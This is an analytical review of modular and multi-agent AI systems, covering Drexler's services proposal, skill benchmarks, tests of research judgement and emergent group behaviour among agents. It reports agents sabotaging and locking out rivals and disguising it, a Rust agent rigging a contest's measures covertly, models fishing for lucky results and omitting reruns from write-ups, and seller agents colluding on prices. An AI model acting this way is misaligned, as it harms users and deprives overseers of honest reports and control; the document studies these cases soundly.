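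Most groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts were misleading. Human groups also repeat what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. The groups failed more because of how they discussed the facts than because the facts were divided among them, since a program that combined the four lists would have given each group the easy version of the problem. But someone has to know that the lists need combining, and a hospital can't always combine them because some facts about patients or staff are confidential.

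### What several agents cost

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background, the agents exchange messages, and they summarise their results at each handoff. Anthropic gives no details of the tests behind this figure, but it charges customers by the token and so has little reason to exaggerate. It recommends several agents in three situations:

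- A subtask produces a lot of text that the rest of the job doesn't need. For example, one agent can read 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and pass on a summary of 50 to 100.
- Parts of the job can run in parallel, such as research into markets in Asia and in Europe. The main gain is thoroughness, because the extra computation often makes the whole job slower.
- The job needs more tools, or more conflicting instructions, than one agent handles well. An agent with over 40 tools for three business platforms often picks the wrong one, so each platform can have its own agent.

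Dividing work by job title often fails. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The agent that writes a piece of software already has the context to decide what its tests should cover, so Anthropic advises having the same agent write the tests. A separate checker can still work well, because it needs only the finished product and clear criteria.

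The best choice also depends on the model. Splitting the job into subgoals improved the results of *WybeCoder* (2026), which generates formally verified programs, when it used Gemini 3, but worsened them when it used GPT-5 or either of two Claude 4.5 models.

### Modules as roles of one model

When specialists differ only in their instructions, one agent can play all their roles. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, merged three small teams this way. In the mathematics team, for example, one agent broke the problem down, another solved it and a third checked the solution. After the merger, one agent did all three steps in a single reply.

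The merged agents used 54% fewer tokens and took 50% less time on average. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% in mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. It stayed at 100% in programming, but that test checked only whether the code was valid Python. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

Merging a team of specialists into one general model changes the team's behaviour if its members use different models, work independently, keep information private or argue opposite sides. Merging Drexler's planners and auditors would therefore save money by removing a safeguard. Even separate agents often make the same choices if they run on the same model. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

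A merged agent also has to pick the right skill. Xiaoxiao Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ *α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)^*γ*)

where *N* is the number of skills, *α* is the accuracy with a small library and *κ* is the size at which accuracy falls to half of *α*. For GPT-4o, *κ* was about 84. Both models chose correctly over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar skills caused much of the trouble, since the models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different ones. Choosing a category first and then a skill within it helped. Newer models may manage larger libraries, but the problem resembles the one Drexler raised in 2019, of matching each request to the right service among thousands.

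### Testing packaged skills

Since late 2025, developers have increasingly distributed such instructions as packaged skills. Each is a folder with written guidance for one kind of task, and often scripts, templates or examples. A general model loads the folder when needed, and the model's parameters don't change. People can write and replace each skill separately, like a module, but the model reads it alongside everything else, so there is no boundary where information gets lost.

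Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million of these packages and ran a controlled test of some of them. Each of 18 combinations of a model and its supporting software attempted 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for the task. The instructions never named the skills, and the researchers rejected any skill that gave away the answer. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on popular public skills for software work, with very different results:

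| | Li and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 87 tasks in eight fields | 980 software requirements |
| Measure | Tasks completed | Automatic checks passed |
| Without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| With skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.6 were used in both tests and gained 11.5 and 20.6 points in the first, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. The choice of tasks probably explains some of it. Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average overstates how much a typical skill helps. Even so, skills lowered scores on 13 of their 87 tasks, often because a skill called for a more elaborate procedure than the task needed. Scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills, but by only 10 on tasks with four or more.

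Han and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only six of their 98 skills, four of them helpful and two harmful. With that many tests, chance alone could produce about five. One of the helpful skills has better support because it helped in all four combinations of model and software. It led agents to use a code library that the task required but that half of the runs without the skill never added. One of the harmful skills contained templates that agents followed even when these conflicted with the task's instructions.

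Their results also weaken the claim that people can test each part separately. When the same model ran in two coding tools, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other. A developer therefore has to test a skill again in each system that will use it. In ordinary use, agents also choose among installed skills and often remember earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) sets out a design for testing agents under both conditions.

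### Which predictions have held up

Many modules are now the same general model given different instructions, much as Ngo expected. This also fits Shah's prediction that integrated systems would take over tasks as they gained data and computing power. Packaged skills in Li and colleagues' test added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software and 9.7 in mathematics, two subjects that models learn more about in training. Kim and colleagues likewise found that teams lose their advantage once a single agent does well enough alone.

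Drexler was right that people can add a capability to a system without retraining it, and that specialised knowledge can partly replace size. With skills, the model MiniMax M2.7 completed 34.9% of the tasks, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 completed without them. His claim that a set of services can be general because it can build the services it lacks held up less well in a small test. When three of the agents had to write their own skills before starting, their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed confident but wrong advice. Drexler's process would have tested the new skills and rejected the bad ones, so this result is stronger evidence against skipping those steps than against his full proposal.

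Dulberg's agent balanced four needs without a planner, which gives some support to the view that direction can come from the modules themselves. However, its designers chose the needs and the rule for combining them.

In these comparisons, integrated systems do better on many tasks, but that doesn't show that they need goals of their own. A general model that loads a packaged skill can still take its goal entirely from the person who made the request.

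## Whether people must supply the overall goal

A system that takes its goal from a request might also manage without the request. The claim that people "must" supply the goal runs together three separate questions:

- Does a composite system need a goal from outside, or can it find a worthwhile one itself?
- Can people state their goals well enough for a system to serve them?
- Will people go on setting goals once the system can do without them?

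Whether an AI system can choose its own goals well is a separate question from whether it ends up choosing them. A hospital's AI system might be very bad at choosing its own goals and still end up doing so because the manager has stopped paying attention.

### What agents do with a free choice

Anthropic came close to testing whether agents need people to give them a goal when it told a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half set out to build a ray tracer, which draws a scene by calculating the paths of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a separate writing workshop, where Anthropic didn't suggest any subjects, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

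So agents will work without a specific goal, but "create something impressive" is already a goal, though a vague one. Programmers have long built ray tracers and compilers to show their skill, and the agents most likely picked up that taste from text people wrote. Nobody had asked them for a compiler, whereas Carlini chose that project for his agents and prepared the tests that defined progress. Anthropic concluded from the bad fantasy games its agents made that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

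### Judging what is worth doing

Choosing a goal well takes judgement about what is worth the effort, and researchers often test this judgement on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Each team wrote out its research question for an AI agent without hinting at promising approaches. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on graphics processors (GPUs) to produce a paper. The teams then graded the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

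The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. But they judged poorly which ideas deserved more time. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

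A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The writing agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Another module in the system therefore supplied some of the missing judgement, but nothing turned repeated rejections into a decision to start again. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

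Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures, so they don't seem specific to one model.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test with a clearer measure of success, which they ran at the research group Epoch AI. They gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and compared the results with a human-designed technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for how much GPT-5.6 Sol's technique slowed training and excluded improvements due to luck, it achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

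Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments in the hope of a lucky result, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because luck can raise a test score more easily than it can improve a paper. Poor judgement doesn't fully explain the shortfall in Owen and Bye's test, because newer models that apparently remembered the human technique also failed to match it.

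In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement by itself by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The leading models ranged from about 41% to 60%. Someone tossing a coin would agree on 46 pairs on average and would do at least as well as Fable 5, which agreed on 55 or so, about one time in 26. Because several models were tested, even the best score could be partly luck. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance.

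However, the "right" answers in this test are the researchers' opinions. The researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussing them, and Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which the researchers felt sure and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers could also discuss a proposal with a colleague, while the models gave a single verdict. The results show that the models' taste differs from the experts', but not necessarily that it is worse.

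### Strong results once the goal is fixed

Models do far better when people have already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent did the coding. On average, the best human expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. With so few problems, this estimate is rough, and the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but *TasteVal* doesn't measure that skill.

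Anthropic reported a similar result for agents that look for ways to correct known faults in other models. On ten faults, each with its own benchmarks, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. The agents apparently needed no help working out how to reach the goal, but people had identified the faults and built the benchmarks.

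The most impressive cases are in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of its models, OpenAI also credits that model with helping to solve long-open problems.

People had chosen these goals long before. Erdős, for example, proposed his conjecture in 1946. A famous conjecture is an unusually good goal for a machine because it has an exact statement and a checkable answer, and generations of mathematicians have judged it worth solving. A system that picked one from a list would still rely on their judgement. Mathematicians also have to come up with conjectures and definitions that turn out to matter, and that ability is much harder to measure in an experiment.

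AI may well learn to choose worthwhile goals. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could use a reliable judge of research quality to train better AI researchers. But the judge would have to learn what counts as good research, most obviously from people, who would then be supplying the goal through training instead of through a request.

### How people can guide a system

People can have a goal without being able to state it well. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that they rarely have to state it correctly in one instruction. He expects them to guide an AI service throughout its development and use, with help from other AI services.

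The first step is to limit the task. Ordinary engineering objectives set bounds on purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. A hospital manager, for example, could ask for shorter waits in three named clinics, over six months, with existing staff and without delaying any cancer patient. This goal is much easier to specify than "improve health", and a mistake in it does less damage.

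The manager will still leave out rules that nobody thinks of, such as a ban on letters so confusing that patients give up their places. Drexler would cover such gaps with his model of human approval, which developers could train on sources ranging from court records to sitcoms, and on hard cases that volunteers invent to fool it. The model could reject a plan to confuse patients, but it couldn't flag letters that would confuse them by accident, because it predicts whether people would approve of an event, not whether the event will happen.

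When the model is unsure, Drexler would have the system ask a person. He expects the model to predict whether people will care about something more reliably than whether they will approve of it, so a question is worth asking when people would probably care and their approval is uncertain. People's answers, and the corrections they make while using the service, could improve every copy of it, so each user would have to answer fewer questions.

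Drexler accepts that this gets harder as tasks get broader. The criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but "intractable" for a task with broad effects on human affairs. One of his examples is medical research. Soares had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Different systems would run experiments, model biology and manage projects, while patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures would oversee the parts that concern them.

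That is a good reply to the kidnapping example, because several overseers could object. It works less well when the overseers want different things. For example, a regulator may want longer trials while a patient wants the drug now. Each can give clear guidance to the system they deal with, but their guidance still conflicts.

### Three clear goals for one program

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a test of such a conflict. Three agents, all using the same model, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The program ran on a single machine that all three could reach. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

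With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work, sabotaged the others' and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the results into four kinds:

- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, in which all but one agent refused to continue the fight;
- truce, in which all three agreed on a way to end it;
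- no settlement.

Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That figure slightly overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one agent first won by force and then reversed its actions. Anthropic notes that its most capable models were not consistently better at making peace and could take forceful action more quickly.

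In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Drexler recommends turning to humans for advice in this way, though the agents did so after the damage had occurred.

The agents reached other truces without involving people. In several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and tried to hide why it chose them. The other two agents accepted defeat and gave up on their users' instructions. The group had settled on a single goal without any person choosing among the three.

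Every agent in this test had a clear, bounded task, but the group had no rule about whose instructions came first. A person could have supplied that rule in a sentence. In a hospital where the finance director and the head of surgery each instruct their own agents, someone has to notice that the rule is missing.

### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Drexler argues that competition gives people who can set goals well little reason to stop doing so. He grants that competition will push people to automate tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, where a slow response loses. But strategic decisions usually have higher stakes, less urgency and less certain criteria. He reasons that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader gives up very little by choosing among them instead of letting the system decide.

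A strategy that people develop slowly can also include fast actions. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions.

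Similar reasoning supports his claim that basic AI research can run fast under human oversight. He distinguishes participation (working inside the research process) from guidance (setting its objectives and assessing its results) and monitoring (watching for danger). Only participation necessarily delays the work, and people could stop participating and still direct the research.

The usual objection is that slow human decisions lose to fast automated ones. If one army automates slightly more of its command than another, it can act before its opponent has finished responding to the previous move. The opponent then has to automate at least as much, and neither side has an obvious place to stop. This competitive threat is a further reason to remove human review, besides Gwern's argument that agents are worth more without it.

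Amdahl's law applies to strategy as well. When AI speeds up the rest of the work, a strategic decision that still takes the same time becomes a bottleneck. If a company's directors take one day to choose a direction and carrying it out takes 90 days, choosing takes up about 1% of the total time. That share rises to about 2% if AI makes the other work twice as fast, and to 25% if AI makes it 30 times as fast.

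AI research seems to be nearer the beginning of that range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). At that speed, a day of deliberation still holds up little progress, but METR also found no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising.

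Competitive pressure is likely to reduce people's participation in the research first. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, companies could gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research before their rivals, which gives them major incentives to take people out of the loop. Drexler could accept that, as long as people still guided and monitored the work. But *When AI starts writing itself* also warns that automation could make it harder for people to understand what happens next, and people who no longer understand the research can't guide it well.

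The objection is strongest in war, where an opponent can punish delay. Drexler answers that people can approve a flexible strategy in advance, and that surprises should rarely require changing strategy at superhuman speed. But his critics worry about those rare surprises, and a strategy that gives AI great flexibility in an emergency also lets it make the strategic decisions when they matter most. A hospital faces much less pressure to decide quickly, because a manager who takes a week over a decision won't lose the hospital to a faster rival. Cost could still push a hospital to hand decisions to AI. Anthropic expects some institutions to have no people in them where agents outcompete people on cost or speed.

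### Where instructions run out

Nearly every request leaves something unspecified, so people also hand over part of the goal to the system. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Models should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

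Under this approach, an instruction is strong evidence of the goal, but the goal itself is whatever the person values. That blurs the line between following a goal and supplying one. Suppose the hospital manager asks for 92% of patients to wait no more than 18 weeks, and the system could do any of the following without further instructions:

1. It keeps patients on the list when they fail to answer a confusing letter, although removing them would help it reach the target.
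2. It treats the patients in most pain first, although this delays the target by a month.
3. It concludes that the manager really cares about health, and moves money from surgery to preventing falls.

Most people would say that the first choice follows the goal and the third supplies a new one. The second could be either, depending on what the manager would say about it. A system can't settle such cases by reading the instruction more carefully, because the instruction doesn't cover them. It can leave the final say with the manager by telling them what it proposes and making the choice easy to reverse. If it makes the second choice without telling the manager, the manager may never learn that there was a decision to make.

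Under the Model Spec, OpenAI, as well as the user, supplies part of the goal. OpenAI sets the boundaries, so a hospital that uses its models is working partly to OpenAI's priorities, even if the hospital's manager has not read them.

Drexler wanted a model of human approval for much the same purpose, but he described it as a component that could check other systems' plans. When a planner checks its plan using its own judgement of what people want, a mistake in that judgement affects both the plan and the check.

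There is conflicting evidence about how good this judgement is. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as much better than its predecessors at understanding what users intend and at restraining itself, and tells customers they can delegate to it with more confidence. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. He relies on impressions and mostly negative user feedback, not a controlled test. However, the same model scored below chance on *TASTE*, where it also had to predict what people would prefer.

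## How a group of AI agents can pursue a goal nobody gave it

Every agent in a network could serve its own user well while the network as a whole moves in a direction no user chose. Drexler conceded in 2019 that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. Researchers have since described ways this could happen, and experiments have shown some of the elements involved.

### General ability spread across a network

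*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork". No single agent would have the full range of human abilities, but a network of agents would, by passing each task to whichever agent does it best.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and the fourth, which recruited the others, writes the summary.

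Shared protocols make such combinations easier to form. Engineers might otherwise have to write a separate connection for each pair of agents, but with a standard such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent needs only one. Agents can then find and delegate tasks to other agents in combinations that nobody planned. The hospital's messaging module might delegate to a translation agent, which uses a medical terminology service, which buys data from another source. The manager who approved the messaging module may never learn that the others are involved.

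The most powerful models are also too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper specialists and software that sends each request to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse as long as connecting them is expensive. If that cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

Testing each agent separately would miss the result. A developer who tests the search agent would correctly find that it can't analyse a company's accounts. The network's ability could also jump when someone adds a better orchestrator, even if the other agents stay the same. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no single member could, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

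Part of their case is already out of date. They pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours, but models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to lose their advantage as single agents improve, so one system might become general before any network does. The argument from cost is less affected, because people may still prefer a cheap specialist to a general model.

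The hypothesis is also mainly about ability. The financial report example has an orchestrator, and the paper only calls it "not inconceivable" that patchwork AGI could emerge without one. The paper describes a network that sets its own objectives and hires people for narrow tasks, but doesn't explain how the network would come to have objectives.

### Group abilities and group goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony has an emergent capability because it can build a mound, which no single termite can do. By Dennett's test, the colony can also have an emergent goal, because the goal "build a mound" may predict the colony's behavior very well but a single termite's behavior poorly.

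The report's AI example is a hypothetical set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out posts that users dislike, but together they could steadily shift the users' political views. The report's best real example is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without a central controller. In February 2025, the report had no real example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

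### Sellers that stop competing

Experiments that Anthropic reported in August 2026 came closer. In one, between three and eight agents all paid the same wholesale price for the goods they sold, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public price board.

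Economists have a standard explanation for such behaviour that doesn't require a shared goal. Suppose *n* sellers charge a high price and share a profit of *π* in each round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly can take the whole *π* once, but the others then cut their prices and nobody makes a profit again. If each seller values next round's profit at a fraction *δ* of this round's, keeping the price high is worth more than undercutting when

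(*π*/*n*) / (1 − *δ*) > *π*, or *δ* > 1 − 1/*n*

With three sellers, *δ* must be above about 0.67, and with eight it must be above 0.875. A patient seller that cares only about its own profit therefore has a reason to keep the price high. Customers pay what they would if one company set all the prices, although no agent has the goal of acting as that company.

The matched prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimums. Sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete fiercely, but those prices are close to cost. Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion but doesn't report how high the matched prices were.

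### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also act alike without influencing each other. In the game-building experiment, for example, all 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 chose the same branch name. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, supporting software and context, so those that share all three tend to make similar choices.

A shared name does little harm, but the same tendency can overwhelm a system. In another experiment, agents managed job requests for a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

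Each agent in that system was trying to get its own jobs accepted, but the combined result was that nearly all of them failed. Someone watching might have suspected a coordinated attack. A group of copies can therefore have a strong collective direction that serves neither its members nor any goal of the group.

### Agreement without instructions

Agents that see each other's choices can also converge by imitation. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) tested this on choices with no right answer. In the method described in the study's preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2024), each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the current opinions of all the others and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory of earlier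 rounds, and nobody tells them to agree.

For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

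Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 3, the next agent chooses that opinion 77% of the time, and the 60% majority tends to grow. If *β* is 0.5, which is below the dividing line of 1, the next agent chooses it only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink.

Complete agreement needs a stronger force. Even in a unanimous group, an agent switches with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *Ne*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when *β* is greater than (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models *β* also falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can be and still agree completely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

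The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups. The preprint reports only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and its result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from measuring *β*. The models tested are also old. The more capable ones generally held larger groups together, so current models may well have higher limits.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to agents' trouble seeing a slight majority in a long list, though they can see a large majority in a list of any length. If this is right, showing each agent a count instead of a list might remove the limit. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, so the explanation remains uncertain.

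Agreeing on an arbitrary label is far from pursuing a goal. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that "a basic ingredient is in place" but that the study doesn't show agents working together on complex tasks (*1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*).

### Opinions that outlast their cause

Imitation can also hold a group in a position that its members would not choose from an even start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran similar experiments with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on real issues. They added a number *h* for the model's own bias:

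*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

With *β* = 3 and *h* = 0.3, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the opinion it favours 86% of the time. That falls to 1.5% if everyone else holds the other opinion. The group's final position therefore depends on where it starts. With a stronger bias, such as *h* = 0.5, the same group would move to the favoured opinion even if it started with the other one.

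The researchers tested this by adding "stubborn" agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones. On a question about gender classification, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's position, and the change lasted after they left. On a question about energy sources, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. No agent remembered the stubborn ones, so the only trace of their influence was the pattern of current opinions. The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck this way on about 60% of the opinion pairs with a Gemini model and 30% with a ChatGPT model.

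"Misalignment" here means only a departure from the position the group reaches when it starts evenly divided, whether or not that position is good for people.

Group size can matter too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. With one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Testing a single agent would have led to the wrong prediction for the group. These results come from simulations that used the models' measured word probabilities, which the researchers checked against direct runs of the models.

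### How roles could form

Agreement makes agents alike, but most complex goals require them to do different things. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, gives a mathematical model of how roles could develop without anyone assigning them. In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each either goes ahead or defers. The table shows what the first agent earns:

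| | Second agent goes | Second agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| First agent goes | −1 | 6 |
| First agent defers | 2 | 3 |

Without roles, each agent does best by going half the time, and both earn 2.5 on average. If exactly one of them goes, they average 4, so they benefit from a way to decide who goes. In the model, each agent has a lasting record of its past choices that others can read imperfectly. The agent whose record shows it going more often goes again, and the other defers. Both choices are added to the records, so a small accidental difference can grow into a stable role. The extra earnings strengthen the conventions that produced them.

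The result depends on the loop gain, Λ, which rises when records last longer, agents read them better, the channel between agents is clearer, or the convention is stronger. A small difference between agents shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − Λ, so it fades when Λ is below 1 and grows when Λ is above 1.

Suppose a network has a loop gain of 0.6. If its operator halves the noise in the channel, the gain doubles to 1.2 and roles appear. No agent has changed, so tests on each agent would detect nothing. But better communication has limits, because agents that are too poor at reading the signals can't reach the threshold no matter how well the operator pairs them.

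The model also predicts that the variation between agents' records grows in proportion to 1/(1 − Λ) below the threshold. The variation is ten times its level at Λ = 0 when Λ is 0.9, and twenty times when Λ is 0.95. An operator with access to the records could use this increase as a warning before any roles appear, unless the gain rises too quickly.

Puelma Touzel uses only mathematics and computer simulation, and cautions that language models may not respond to incentives as the theory assumes. The payoffs are also built into the model, so the model explains how a division of labour could arise but not where a new goal would come from.

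Agents have also developed specialised roles in more controlled experiments. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a Harvard project in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money, and gradually specialise without a central controller. On several tasks, groups of limited agents did better than a stronger system working alone. The designers still chose the tasks and the rewards.

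At least one case has occurred outside a designed experiment. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents that had started separately on their own tasks began to coordinate through a shared channel, without an orchestrator.

### What would show a collective goal

On the evidence so far, all these cases can be explained without a collective goal. The sellers have the same incentive, the copies have the same model, and the agents in the opinion experiments imitate each other. Coordination through a shared channel may simply help each agent finish its own task. Researchers can still test whether a group is more than a collection of similar agents.

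Riedl designed such a test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In his main experiments, ten agents each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 250. If all ten say 30, the total is too high, and if they all drop to 20, it is too low. Agents that react identically can swing back and forth like this, so the group does better if some hold steady while others adjust.

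Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, seeing one of two tossed coins doesn't show whether they match, but seeing both does. One of his measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* again measures how much one thing reveals about another. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. Riedl also shuffled the data between agents to see whether it mattered which agent did what.

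Groups given plain instructions had synergy but little useful coordination. Giving each agent a persona made the differences between agents stable. Agents complemented each other in ways that served the target only when they had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that performance improves only when agents are both integrated and different from one another.

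This test can identify an integrated group, but Riedl gave his agents their goal. To show that a group has a goal nobody gave it, researchers would need evidence that the group keeps finding new ways to reach the same outcome when the old ones are blocked, and that the members' own goals don't explain this. Anthropic's pricing game provides only the first kind of evidence. When the agents lost their private channel, they used the public board, but each agent's own profit goal is enough to explain the switch.

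A stronger experiment would also remove the individual incentive, which suggests a different test for each case:

| Behaviour | Explanation without a collective goal | Evidence for a collective goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep prices high | Each one earns more | With a fixed fee for every seller, they still find new ways to keep prices up |
| Agents settle on one opinion | Each one follows the majority | With the others' opinions hidden, they look for another way to restore the same opinion |
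| Agents take on stable roles | Each one earns more in its role | With the rewards for roles gone, they reorganise to achieve the same overall result |

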